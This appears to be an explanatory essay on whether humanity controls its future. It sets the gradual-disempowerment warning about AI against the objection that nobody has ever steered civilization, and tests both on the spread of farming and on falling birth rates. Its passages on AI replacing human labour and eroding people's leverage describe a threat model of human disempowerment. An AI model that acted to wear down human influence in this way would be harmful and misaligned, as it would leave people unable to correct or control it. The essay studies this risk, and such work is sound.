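# Whether humanity currently holds meaningful collective control over its future

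## The warning that control will be lost and the reply that it was never held

Gradual disempowerment is the possible slow and lasting loss of human influence over society as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in work, government and culture, without a sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the best-known version of the warning in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). The paper describes a future in which each AI system may do roughly what its owner wants and people still lose their say over how society develops, whereas many older warnings concern a machine that seizes power against its makers' will. GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025) applies the same idea to systems that people can still switch off.

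A common objection to the warning that humanity will lose control to AI is that no person or body has ever steered civilization. On this view, markets, rival states and slow changes in custom brought it to where it is, and AI cannot take away control that people never held. The disagreement is partly about AI but mostly about how much control people have today, and of what kind. That control is the baseline for judging any later loss. If it is close to zero, those who give the warning must restate it or drop it. If it is substantial, the objection fails, although somebody still has to say what that control consists of.

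### Six claims about societal systems

The 2025 paper makes six claims about societal systems, which are large arrangements, such as an economy, a state or a culture, that are shaped by many people's actions and in turn shape those people's lives.

1. Societal systems today are fairly well aligned with people. They tend to reward and produce outcomes that people want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue.
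2. Two things keep them aligned. People act on purpose to steer them, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both influences weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may respond to those rewards more effectively than people do, and so make the outcomes worse.
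5. The systems act on one another, so a drift in one can cause a drift in the rest. A rich company can pay for influence over the law, for example, and then use the law to grow richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and together, people end up disempowered, perhaps to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive. The authors regard that as an existential catastrophe.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and treats this as close to its own definition of loss of control. People command resources by owning a house or earning a wage, and influence outcomes by voting, striking or persuading others. A comfortable pensioner in a dictatorship may have the resources without the influence. The description does not mention a plan for humanity or anyone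 who carries one out.

Claim 2 is the centre of the argument. The paper distinguishes explicit from implicit alignment. Explicit alignment comes from acts meant to steer society, such as voting. Implicit alignment comes from a system's need for human participation, whether or not anybody intends the effect. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its people healthy and schooled. A general needs soldiers who will obey, and an employer has to offer terms that workers will accept. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of the paper, describes the alignment of societal systems as "stable only because of the necessity of human participation". "Only" is a strong word, since it ranks this need above elections, courts and protest. One reason to accept the ranking is that explicit alignment itself depends on participation. Rulers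 respect a vote partly because the voters could otherwise stop working, withhold taxes or refuse to fight.

In this argument, AI is a substitute for people. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper machines can undercut firms that do not, and ministries and armies face much the same competition from their rivals. Decision-makers at every level would therefore feel pressure to reduce human involvement, in art and companionship as well as in paid work and government, even if nobody disliked people or wanted them out of the way.

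*Gradual Disempowerment* says in a footnote to claim 1 that societal systems are not necessarily just and do not satisfy human preferences entirely. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, challenges the premise that these systems are "fairly aligned". Its author asks how anyone established this, and whether a public's failure to overturn the systems is any evidence that they serve it. The author suspects that institutions had lost much of their ability to notice and correct mistakes before AI arrived. On this account, people once had some control and have been losing it for decades, which differs from the complaint that they never had any.

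### The reply that nobody steers

Edward Lee, a computer engineer at Berkeley, makes this objection bluntly in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021). He first asks who "we" are. He finds it "patently absurd" that all 7.8 billion people then alive could collectively control anything, and he shows no more confidence in Silicon Valley's engineers, Wall Street's investors or politicians. He then asks what control would be. A driver on fixed roads has control in the ordinary sense, but Lee compares people who steer technology to a driver whose every turn changes the roads ahead.

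Lee's own answer to the question in his title is no: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He thinks that technology evolves. After forty years of writing software, he gave up what he calls digital creationism, the belief that a technology results from deliberate top-down design. He came to see engineers as agents of mutation, whose products survive or fail according to the tools, users and culture around them. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy existing boats, and nobody copies a boat that sank on its first voyage, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that Facebook, similarly, may owe more to teenagers than to programmers.

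Lee does not conclude that effort is pointless. He writes immediately afterwards that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. He thinks privacy laws, his main example of failure, have disappointed because legislators aimed them at companies and ignored users, who give up their privacy even after being told what will happen to it. He would also try public education and stronger libel laws. Someone who expects such measures to work cannot think that outcomes lie beyond human influence. Lee rejects a narrower idea, which he poses as a question in his slides for a 2022 lecture: do engineers, programmers, business leaders or users determine the outcome of technology development? A person could answer no and still believe that each of them has some effect.

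The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar position. His essay for a contest on how humanity should steer its future, which he introduced in Overcoming Bias' *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a wide, fast, murky river at night, with rough water ahead. The swimmer should look for rocks and the few places within reach, then swim a little to one side, rather than foolishly spend time imagining a nicer river. Hanson grants that the future is the sum of everyone's actions, but he argues that people have little ability to coordinate those actions, and less as distances and time spans grow. There is no world government, and existing organizations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. He claims that today's world is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it.

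That last claim is hard to test, and Hanson's blog post offers no historical evidence for it. A reader who commented on Hanson's contest entry, *look hard then steer slightly*, pointed out that if the claim holds for the future, it should also hold for people in 1900 looking towards 2000, which raises the question of how inevitable the course of the twentieth century was. The claim also covers only attempts to shape the distant future. Ancestors who made no such attempts still cleared fields, fought neighbours and raised children in the ways they preferred.

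The third version comes from Tom Murphy, an emeritus professor of physics at the University of California, San Diego. In *The Ride of Our Lives*, on his blog Do the Math, he compares the human path to "an amusement park ride equipped with an ornamental steering wheel". Children turn the wheel, but the ride follows the track. He argues that whatever gives a group a short-term advantage over its rivals will spread, because groups that refuse it lose and disappear. The full text, which Resilience published in July 2022, covers fire, farming, scientific thinking, fossil fuels, technology, capitalism and democracy. People discussed some of these but never decided together whether to have them. Murphy calls such technologies "obligate", a term he takes from the thinker Daniel Schmachtenberger, meaning that a group must use them or drop out. A year later, in *Our Time on the River* (2023), he reduced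 the argument to a point of game theory about the advantage adopters had over their neighbours.

Murphy's mechanism explains why a single tribe had no real choice, but all the tribes together may have had one, since a general agreement to refuse a technology would have removed the penalty for refusing. Murphy would presumably answer that no such agreement was ever feasible, and that seems right for the prehistoric cases. He is also less resigned than his metaphor suggests, and calls himself a wild-eyed optimist deep down. He writes that people have not exercised agency so far because they never had to, and that they might still learn to.

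Arguments that nobody steers the future mostly attribute the direction of change to markets, competition between states, and cultural evolution. In a market, firms and households respond to prices, and millions of separate bargains determine what an economy makes and who grows rich in it. States compete for territory, trade and security, so a government that gives up a useful weapon or tax while its neighbours keep theirs may fall behind them or vanish. In cultural evolution, customs and values change through variation, copying and the unequal success of the groups that hold them, so a custom can spread because its holders had more children or won more wars, whatever anyone thought of it. Each process creates competitive pressure to adopt whatever helps a group or firm beat its rivals, whether or not anyone wants the result. Hanson has more recently argued that cultures now drift towards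 harmful values, with falling birth rates as a leading symptom, and some writers hold that nobody can steer technology at all.

The idea that societies take shapes nobody intended is much older than AI. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his example, the first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson distrusted stories about great lawgivers such as Lycurgus of Sparta, because people credit a founder with foreseeing what only experience could have taught. According to Online Library of Liberty's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson*, the economist Friedrich Hayek took Ferguson's remark about human design as a starting point for his notion of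 spontaneous order. Hayek thought that unplanned orders often serve people better than planned ones.

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, put the same thought in terms of mechanics. In a letter to Joseph Bloch of 21 September 1890, which appears in the *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*, he describes history as the resultant of countless individual wills that push in different directions. Each person's will obstructs everyone else's, and in the better-known translation Engels writes that "what emerges is something that no one willed". That line gives the objection only partial support, because Engels then warns Bloch not to conclude that individual wills count for nothing. Each contributes to the resultant and is to that extent part of it, so everybody may have influenced an outcome that nobody chose.

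### The objection step by step

Lee, Hanson and Murphy write as essayists, and none of them lays the objection out in full. One can reconstruct it like this:

1. A group can lose only what it already possesses.
2. A group controls its future only if some person or body sets goals for the group and achieves them.
3. Humanity has no such person or body.
4. So humanity does not control its future.
5. So humanity has no control for AI to take away.

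Lines 4 and 5 follow from the premises, so a critic has to either reject one of the first three lines or accept line 5 and argue that the warning still holds.

Few people would dispute premise 1, but it leaves out the loss of a prospect. A child who has never learned to read can lose the chance to learn. If humanity might one day acquire the agency that Murphy hopes for, and AI closed off that possibility, people would lose something even on his account. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a similar loss in its definition of permanent disempowerment, which requires that surviving people lose meaningful influence and, permanently, every realistic means of restoring it. Depending on machines or temporarily handing over decisions is not enough. However, the word "restoring" implies that people had some influence earlier, which is the point in dispute.

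Premise 2 seems like common sense, and Chin and colleagues also define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. But they let a collective set its goals by some collective method, and they count goals that nobody has spelled out, pursued through systems that nobody designed from scratch. So even a definition based on goals need not require a central body. Kulveit and his co-authors are even further from premise 2, since people could command resources and influence outcomes with nobody in charge. The objectors can reasonably reply that every drop of water contributes to a river's course, yet nobody thinks the drops control it. A defender of the warning who relies on Engels's point must explain what people have that the drops lack. The most likely answer is that outcomes in some way follow what people want, and whether they do is an empirical question.

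Premise 3 is a claim of fact, and Chin and colleagues accept half of it. They say that humanity has no defined locus of authority and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from billions of people interacting through culture and markets. But they write that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat", which Murphy denies in nearly the same words. They cite the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as partial machinery for setting common goals, but premise 2 also requires achieving them. Another of their examples is the growth of Christianity in Rome during a third-century plague, when Christians nursed the sick whom others abandoned and more people came to see the merit of the faith. Lee could cite this for his own side, as a case of ideas spreading because the groups that held them survived.

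The word "humanity" in the premises also has two readings. It can mean a single agent, which would need some way of making decisions, or people in general, individually or by country. Governments, trade unions and companies do set goals and sometimes reach them. A warning that most people will lose whatever influence they have over their country's laws or their employer's decisions does not require Lee's impossible "we" of 7.8 billion. Hanson can reply that such local influence adds up to very little over a century, and the objectors would then need to show that it adds up to more.

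Someone may also accept line 5 and still fear what AI will do. Whether people will have less freedom to choose their future is a separate question from whether that future will be worse for them. For example, a civilization that nobody controls can feed people for generations and then stop feeding them.

### Four questions to put to a case

"Control" covers too much for a yes or no answer to be informative. We can ask four more precise questions about any particular outcome, from the spread of farming to the repair of the ozone layer. Alain's fishing boats are a convenient small example to try them on.

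Deliberate steering means that some person or body sets a goal for the whole and brings it about. Nobody did this for the Breton boat, which took its form as builders copied the boats that weren't wrecked. Lee, Hanson and Murphy mostly mean this kind of control when they say that humanity has little or none.

An outcome is responsive if it would have differed had people wanted something else, and this can be true even if no one steers it. The sea rules out hulls that sink, but many different hulls float, and builders choose among those with their buyers in mind. Had Bretons cared more about racing than about catching herring, they would probably have ended up with other boats. No one can rerun history with different wishes, so evidence has to come from comparison, for instance between places or periods in which people wanted different things.

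The power to correct is the ability to change or reverse an outcome people dislike. A port unhappy with its boats could copy a neighbour's, unless its last boatbuilder had died. People routinely hand over decisions without losing this power, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also makes clear, so long as they keep ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. The power may also exist in principle but be too disruptive to use. In the same 2022 slides, Lee asks whether people can really pull the plug, and what would happen today if they had to shut down every computer in the world.

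Leverage is the influence that people have because those who run a system need their work, money, consent or military service. A boat owner cannot fish without a crew. If the crew refuse to board a dangerous boat, the owner has to find a safer one, even if the port has no safety rules and the crew have no vote. An owner whose boats sailed themselves could ignore the crew's objections. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to bring this change across whole economies and states.

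## The spread of farming

People began to farm about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land that runs from the eastern Mediterranean to the Persian Gulf. People elsewhere, including in China, later began farming independently. Nearly everyone now lives on what farmers grow, although nobody decided that the species should give up hunting and gathering. This is the strongest example for the objection that humanity has never steered its future. If people had no say in the largest change yet in how they live, Lee, Hanson and Murphy have good reason to doubt that humanity steers much else.

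### How farming could win without a decision

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi attributes the spread of farming to competition between communities. A field yields more food than the same area of wild land, so it feeds more people. The farming community grows until it needs more land, and the people on that land are often foragers. When the two fight, the larger side tends to win. The foragers can then move away, die, or take up farming. Over thousands of years, these contests leave almost everyone farming.

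Farming can spread without anybody wanting a world of farmers at any step. Parents feed their children, and villages look for land. A band that refuses to farm while its neighbours accept will eventually face a larger village, as Murphy's argument about obligate technologies predicts. Assadi adds that Stone Age technology made a general agreement to refuse impossible.

The population part of the argument has good support. According to Discover magazine, geneticists estimated that populations grew five times faster after farming began than in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. Assadi also writes that early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, and that most people would therefore probably have rejected farming if they could have chosen. The geographer Jared Diamond called its adoption "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi thinks "mistake" is the wrong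 word, since no one made the decision.

### Whether farmers spread or only their methods

Foragers may have taken up farming after seeing their neighbours' fields. If so, farming spread because individual households chose it, and its spread is much weaker evidence for the objection. Archaeologists argued over this for decades, partly because pots and grain look much the same whether migrants brought them or locals copied them. Genetic evidence can help distinguish the two, because migrants bring their ancestry with them.

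In 1991 Robert Sokal and colleagues, whose work Assadi cites, compared genetic differences among living Europeans with the dates at which farming reached their regions, and concluded that farmers had migrated. But living people also carry traces of many later migrations, so DNA from ancient skeletons is more direct evidence. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* credits Bramanti and colleagues with turning the debate towards migration by showing that central Europe's first farmers differed sharply in their DNA from its hunter-gatherers. According to *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, which adds 317 ancient genomes, ancestry from Anatolia (now in Turkey) reached the Balkans about 8,700 years ago and Denmark about 5,900 years ago. This ancestry largely replaced that of local foragers west of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic.

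LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, estimated how many foragers converted to farming. They simulated individuals who move, mate, compete for food and die on a map of Europe, and who sometimes learn farming from farmers nearby. They then found the rate of learning that best reproduced the ancestry of 618 people who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. Ancestry was more informative than the speed of the advance, roughly a kilometre a year, which hardly changed across plausible rates of learning. Learning rates above about 0.3 per cent a year would have left farmer ancestry below half across most of the simulated land, far less than was found in the skeletons. The best fit was about 0.1 per cent, which means that one farmer in a thousand converted one forager each year. The estimate changed little when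 they added mountains, faster travel along coasts and rivers, or a different mortality curve.

This is strong evidence that farming spread through Europe more by farmers migrating than by foragers learning to farm. It isn't evidence of war. The simulation contains no battles, only competition for resources between a dense population and a sparse one, so disease or hunger among the foragers would fit the ancestry as well as defeat in war. Europe was not typical of everywhere. In Anatolia, local hunter-gatherers became farmers, and *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* (Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that foragers' ancestry largely persisted in that part of North Africa. But continuity does not prove that people there chose farming freely. LaPolice and colleagues found a wide range of learning rates at which migration still drives the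 advance but local ancestry survives, and foragers may learn to farm because farmers have taken their hunting grounds.

### Whether early farmers lived worse

Adult height partly reflects food and illness in childhood, so researchers use it as a rough measure of health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found that height fell around the start of farming in 14 analyses from several continents. Migration complicates the comparison because newcomers may have had genes for shorter bodies.

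Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. For 167 prehistoric Europeans, they compared height estimated from the bones with relative height predicted from DNA. People of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.82 centimetres shorter than predicted, relative to the foragers before them. The gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres, and was no longer statistically significant, once the team allowed more fully for ancestry. Only 23 of the skeletons were from before farming, and the genetic scores accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in height.

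In the largest of these skeletal studies, *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation*, Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) measured 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions and found no single trend in height. In several regions people were already getting shorter before they farmed. Men's height in the Levant, on the eastern Mediterranean, began falling about 20,000 years ago, and height there held steady once farming was established. Height also stayed fairly stable in China, but it rose in Central Europe between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago.

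Shorter bodies may not mean that farming made people worse off in every respect. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports smaller bodies, shorter gaps between births and a growing population among early farmers in the central Mediterranean. One explanation is that their bodies used less energy for growth and more for reproduction. If so, the change that made individuals smaller also produced the population growth that Assadi's mechanism requires.

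Early farmers in many places were probably less healthy than foragers, though by how much is uncertain and the pattern varies. Height also leaves out much that people care about, such as company, safety or stored food for the winter. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi concedes that no memoirs survive in which people explain that they never wanted to farm.

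### People who delayed, mixed or gave up

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue against the idea that taking up farming was irreversible. They describe peoples who grew a little and foraged a lot, and others who knew of farming and did without it. One of their examples is Britain, where people gave up cereals around 3300 BC and went back to gathering hazelnuts while keeping their cattle and pigs.

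Recent DNA work adds cases of slow or partial change. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* describes people who lived in the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse between 4400 and 3800 BC, several centuries into the region's Neolithic by the usual European timetable, and still had 37 to 100 per cent forager ancestry. Elsewhere in central and western Europe, the arrival of farming generally cut that share below 30 per cent. Stock and colleagues write that people around the Baltic adopted pottery about 7,400 years ago but kept hunting and gathering, and did not farm on a large scale until about 4,000 years ago.

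These people may have been refusing to farm for those three thousand years, but Stock and colleagues attribute the delay mostly to climate, since crops from south-west Asia grew poorly in short northern summers. Critics of Graeber and Wengrow, including the historian Walter Scheidel, object that the pair celebrate variety and choice but neglect the material pressures that eventually made farming nearly universal. Both sides can be right, because a community could have real options for centuries even if its choice hardly affected the long-run result.

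### What Assadi means by an evolutionary future

Assadi uses farming as a precedent for what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". To qualify, the actual world must differ greatly and lastingly from the one that would have come about if the dominant actors before the competition had been able to choose its course. Competition that someone sets up for a purpose, such as an election, doesn't count.

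The definition leaves open whether the result is good. Assadi says in the interview that he cares mainly about whether anyone could choose, so farming would still matter to him as an unchosen change even if it had turned out well. He also asks what people would have wanted beforehand, because competition can change tastes. Even if a farmer's great-grandchildren love the farm, we can't infer from that what the foragers would have chosen.

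Assadi counts any course within the "bargaining range" of the dominant actors as chosen, even if the compromise leaves all of them partly dissatisfied. For example, three powers that want three different worlds might settle on a fourth that none of them would have picked alone, because each prefers it to no deal. Without this rule, almost any future that more than one party shaped would count as unchosen, including one that a well-run democracy had voted for.

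The phrase "dominant actors" means that a future can count as chosen even if a handful of rulers choose it and everyone else hates it. Assadi asks whether anyone steers the future, so a yes would not show that most people have any control over it.

He names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants, because it would hold a monopoly on force. None has ever existed, and one that lasted a million years would still cover only a small part of the time left to life on Earth.
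- Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central power. Assadi's example, from the economist Elinor Ostrom, is the fishing town of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves.
- A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its rivals. Before farmers had ships that could reach them, foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, could go on foraging however many people farmed elsewhere.

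Any one of these might be enough, though none guarantees success. Assadi thinks that if all three are missing, an evolutionary future is unavoidable, and he derives a lower bound from this:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts each of the three terms at 70 per cent gets a probability of at least 34 per cent, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out first. To bring the bound below 1 per cent with three equal terms, they would have to think each safeguard nearly 80 per cent likely to work, even if the earlier ones had failed.

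The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the claim that competition always wins unless something on the list stops it. That claim fits today's world awkwardly, because there is no world government and coordination is patchy, yet Assadi attributes lasting constitutions and many features of the world religions to contingent choice rather than competitive success. However, he says in the interview that the balance now somewhat favours defence because nuclear weapons protect even weak states, so one of his conditions may already partly hold.

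### Why the pressure may be weak today

Assadi argues that the modern period is unusual because economies have grown faster than populations, leaving people much richer than they need to be to survive. A rich community can keep costly customs for generations, while one near starvation cannot afford many of them. Hanson calls this period the "dreamtime". Assadi argues that it could end if technology approaches its physical limits while the population keeps growing, which would bring people back towards subsistence.

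His other reason is the pace of technical change. Selection takes time to eliminate bad institutions, and a new technology may arrive before an institution that is a handicap under the current one has lost out. If invention slowed, selection could catch up.

Both arguments concern the very long run, and the one about population is weaker. Assadi calls it an open question whether groups with many children will come to dominate, and he recommends a paper that argues against the idea. For the present, though, his two reasons weigh against applying the Neolithic case directly to the modern world. If people now have slack that early farmers lacked, they may also have more say over their future.

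### Why an unchosen past does not settle the future

The foragers' main obstacle was that no one could have organized a worldwide decision. Assadi observes that this obstacle is partly technological, so the past is a poor guide to whether it will remain. He considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. Such systems might enforce agreements. They might also preserve a set of goals indefinitely, since software can be copied, does not age, and can go back to an earlier version if its goals drift. Reliable lie detection might make treaties easier to trust, and much longer lives would slow the change in values that comes with each new generation.

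Assadi would say humanity had chosen its future if some group of humans once decided what goals to give the machines. That group could be very small. The same technology could also speed up competition, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined beings that outcompete everyone else by giving up leisure, play and eventually consciousness, and concluded that under some conditions only global coordination could prevent this.

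*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024), an essay on the Strange Cities blog, places farming in a longer history of processes that had no foresight. (Douglas also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.) Physics gave rise to life, and evolution gave rise to culture, without foresight. Early cultural change lacked it too. People made cheese long before they knew of bacteria, and hunter-gatherers did not know how large the world was, so they could hardly have made plans for all of it.

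People today can look ahead a little. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that poor understanding, little concern for the distant future and trouble coordinating stop people from choosing the world's long-run course. They call these barriers "of degree". The abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations show that people have some capacity to understand, care and coordinate, though every such effort also had consequences its supporters didn't expect. If a powerful enough group or coalition gained enough foresight, concern and coordination, it could decide which new forces to allow, and they think such a transition is very likely at some point. It need not involve a single ruler, and it might go badly.

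This shows only that collective control is possible. The paper acknowledges that the world falls far short on all three counts, and that its growing complexity might always outrun people's foresight. But anyone who argues that people can't choose their future because nobody chose farming has to explain why none of the obstacles could shrink. One already has, since people now know how large the world is and the foragers did not.

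### The four questions

Nobody directed the spread of farming as a whole. Villages chose where to clear land, and perhaps whom to fight, but no one set a goal for the species or even for Europe.

Over the long run, the spread of farming responded little to people's preferences. Even if most people had preferred foraging, the result would have been similar, provided that some communities farmed and their populations grew. People could affect the timing and the mixture locally, as the wetland peoples of the Rhine and Meuse perhaps did, but climate makes it hard to tell how much of the delay was due to their wishes.

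People could give up farming early on, but this became harder as their numbers grew. Britons could abandon cereals while their population was small and they still had herds and woodland. LaPolice and colleagues begin one of their models with twenty times as many farmers as foragers per unit of land. If that is roughly right, a region full of farmers could not have gone back to foraging without most of them starving.

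The case begins to count against the objection when we consider the foragers' bargaining power. Farmers needed land but not the foragers' work, taxes or consent, so foragers who lived on good soil had little to bargain with. These foragers had decided where to camp, what to hunt and whom to admit to their territory, and within a few thousand years most of their descendants, where there were any, could no longer do so. The foragers lost this control over their own lives even though nobody had been steering humanity before the farmers came.

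## Falling birth rates

Farming communities displaced neighbouring foragers partly by raising more children. Today people in most countries have too few children to replace themselves, and no government, church or company set out to cause this worldwide. Because family size depends on custom and values as well as money, the decline is a good test of whether anyone controls cultural change. Unlike the foragers, who had little say in losing their land, most couples today decide for themselves how many children to have.

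Demographers measure the decline with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates for each age. Without migration, a population eventually holds steady at a rate of about 2.1, or a little more where many children die young. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The IISD, a think tank that tracks UN policy, notes that more than half of all countries are below 2.1 and that the UN expects world population to peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion.

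In a newer, lower estimate, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that the world had probably fallen below replacement fertility that year. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, they know of no earlier time when this happened, even during wars or pandemics. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the two economists expect population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects.

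### South Korea's attempt to raise births

South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 births per woman in 2023, the lowest ever recorded for any country, according to Space Daily's *In 2025, South Korea's fertility rate was just 0.8 births per woman* (2026). At that rate, a hundred adults would have about 34 children and 12 grandchildren.

South Korea began promoting family planning in the early 1960s to reduce births. Fertility dropped below replacement in the 1980s, but the government did not formally abandon the policy until 1996, and it adopted its first plan to raise births in 2006. Since then it has spent hundreds of trillions of won, according to Space Daily, on programs such as childcare, parental leave, housing and cash for newborns. These totals overstate the effort, since researchers at the Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, reported in 2024 that only about half of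 the previous year's 47 trillion won went to measures directly related to low births.

The cash payments seem to have had a small effect. Local governments paid different amounts in different years, so the economist Wookun Kim could compare births across places and periods. He estimated that the national fertility rate in 2015 would have been about 5 per cent lower without the payments. The rate that year was 1.24 children per woman, so the payments added roughly 0.06. Over the next eight years the rate fell by more than 40 per cent.

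Births have since recovered somewhat. *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives a rate of 0.80 births per woman for 2025, and *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives 0.9 for the third quarter of 2026. By September births had risen for 27 months in a row. The statistics ministry credits more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes towards having children. The larger number of people in their thirties cannot explain much of the rise in the rate, about 11 per cent in a year, because the rate is measured per woman.

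The Korea Times' *Childbirths rise 13.6% in May* (2026) attributes the rebound partly to marriages after the pandemic and partly to government efforts, without saying how much each contributed. Since the rate kept falling through most of the years of heavy spending, money alone probably doesn't explain the rebound. Payments may still affect when couples register a marriage, but it is much easier to delay registration for a payment than to have a child for one. Marriages fell by 11.7 per cent in September 2026, and the ministry thinks couples put off registering partly because of a holiday and partly because the government had announced payments for newlyweds from the following year.

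### The children people want and the children they have

Surveys suggest that many people have fewer children than they want. In much of Europe, the average stated ideal has stayed at about two children or slightly more, while the fertility rate has fallen well below that. In 2023, Americans told Gallup that the ideal family had 2.7 children on average, when the country's fertility rate was about 1.6 children per woman.

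Gallup, however, asks about the ideal number of children for "a family", so people may describe their picture of family life rather than their own plans. They can also state an ideal without giving anything up for it. Someone may sincerely want three children but want a career, a city flat and free evenings more.

In a survey of fourteen countries for a 2025 United Nations Population Fund report, nearly one in five adults of reproductive age did not expect to have the number of children they wanted, and some of them expected to have too many. Money was the most common obstacle, mentioned by 39 per cent of all respondents and 58 per cent of those in South Korea. People therefore have considerable but incomplete control over the size of their families. The gap between the number of children people want and the number they expect is too small to explain the whole decline in birth rates, because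 many people now want fewer children than their grandparents had.

### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Robin Hanson has spent several years studying why people came to want fewer children. In the Nothing Human interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he explains that he began with fertility because standard growth models imply that innovation stops when population shrinks. When he looked for the causes of low fertility, he found about half a dozen cultural trends that all contributed to it. His Overcoming Bias post *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists 32 trends, including later marriage, more years of schooling and more demanding standards for parents. He wanted to know why so many customs had changed at once in ways that discourage having children.

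Hanson's answer, which he calls cultural drift, treats cultural evolution as natural selection at two levels. Some habits can vary within a culture, as when one firm tries a new production method and its rivals copy it. Others, such as the age at which respectable people marry, are hard for anyone to change alone because the neighbours disapprove. He compares these shared norms to the features that all members of a species must have in common. They improve mainly when whole cultures compete and some fail.

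*Our Big Oops* is his clearest short statement of what went wrong. Selection among cultures can keep norms adaptive, meaning suited to the survival and growth of the groups that hold them, only if four conditions are good enough:

- **Variety.** Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. Nation-building reduced them to a few hundred, and Hanson thinks the world's elites now share a single culture.
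- **Selection pressure.** War, famine and disease used to destroy a village whose customs served it badly, and its neighbours took over the land. Today, he writes, "cultures hardly ever die anymore."
- **Pace of change in the surroundings.** The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. Hanson puts the earlier pace at about a thousand years per doubling.
- **Pace of change within cultures.** Peasants tried to live as their parents had. Modern societies admire activists who change customs, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the new customs help a group last.

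He thinks the first two have weakened and the last two have sped up, so norms now drift with little to correct them. The main remaining selection comes from differences in birth rates between groups, and it takes centuries to work. If nothing changes, he expects population, the economy and innovation to decline, and insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, to inherit the world.

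Hanson's theory is therefore a version of the objection that nobody steers humanity's future. He adds that unsteered change used to work tolerably well, but that the mechanism which made it work has broken.

Hanson's spring 2025 post *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* begins with futurists' long-standing dream that humanity will come together and consciously decide its fate. He opens another post from that spring by observing that most possible solutions to cultural drift would leave humanity with little conscious collective control. Bringing back poverty or war, or splitting the world into isolated cultures, would restart blind selection without letting anyone choose its direction.

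By July 2026 Hanson preferred another approach. On Overcoming Bias he proposed replacing accidental variation and selection with "deliberate steering", which would require people to learn to manage cultures, find more competent forms of government and come to value adaptation itself. He thinks the change in values would be the hardest. A reader replied that a company can define its members, leaders and goals, but a modern society cannot easily decide who steers it. Hanson partly agrees, writing in *A Governance Innovation Crisis* that no proven competent mechanism exists yet. He was still looking for one in October 2026, when he warned that without it civilizations might keep rising and falling indefinitely.

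### Objections to cultural drift

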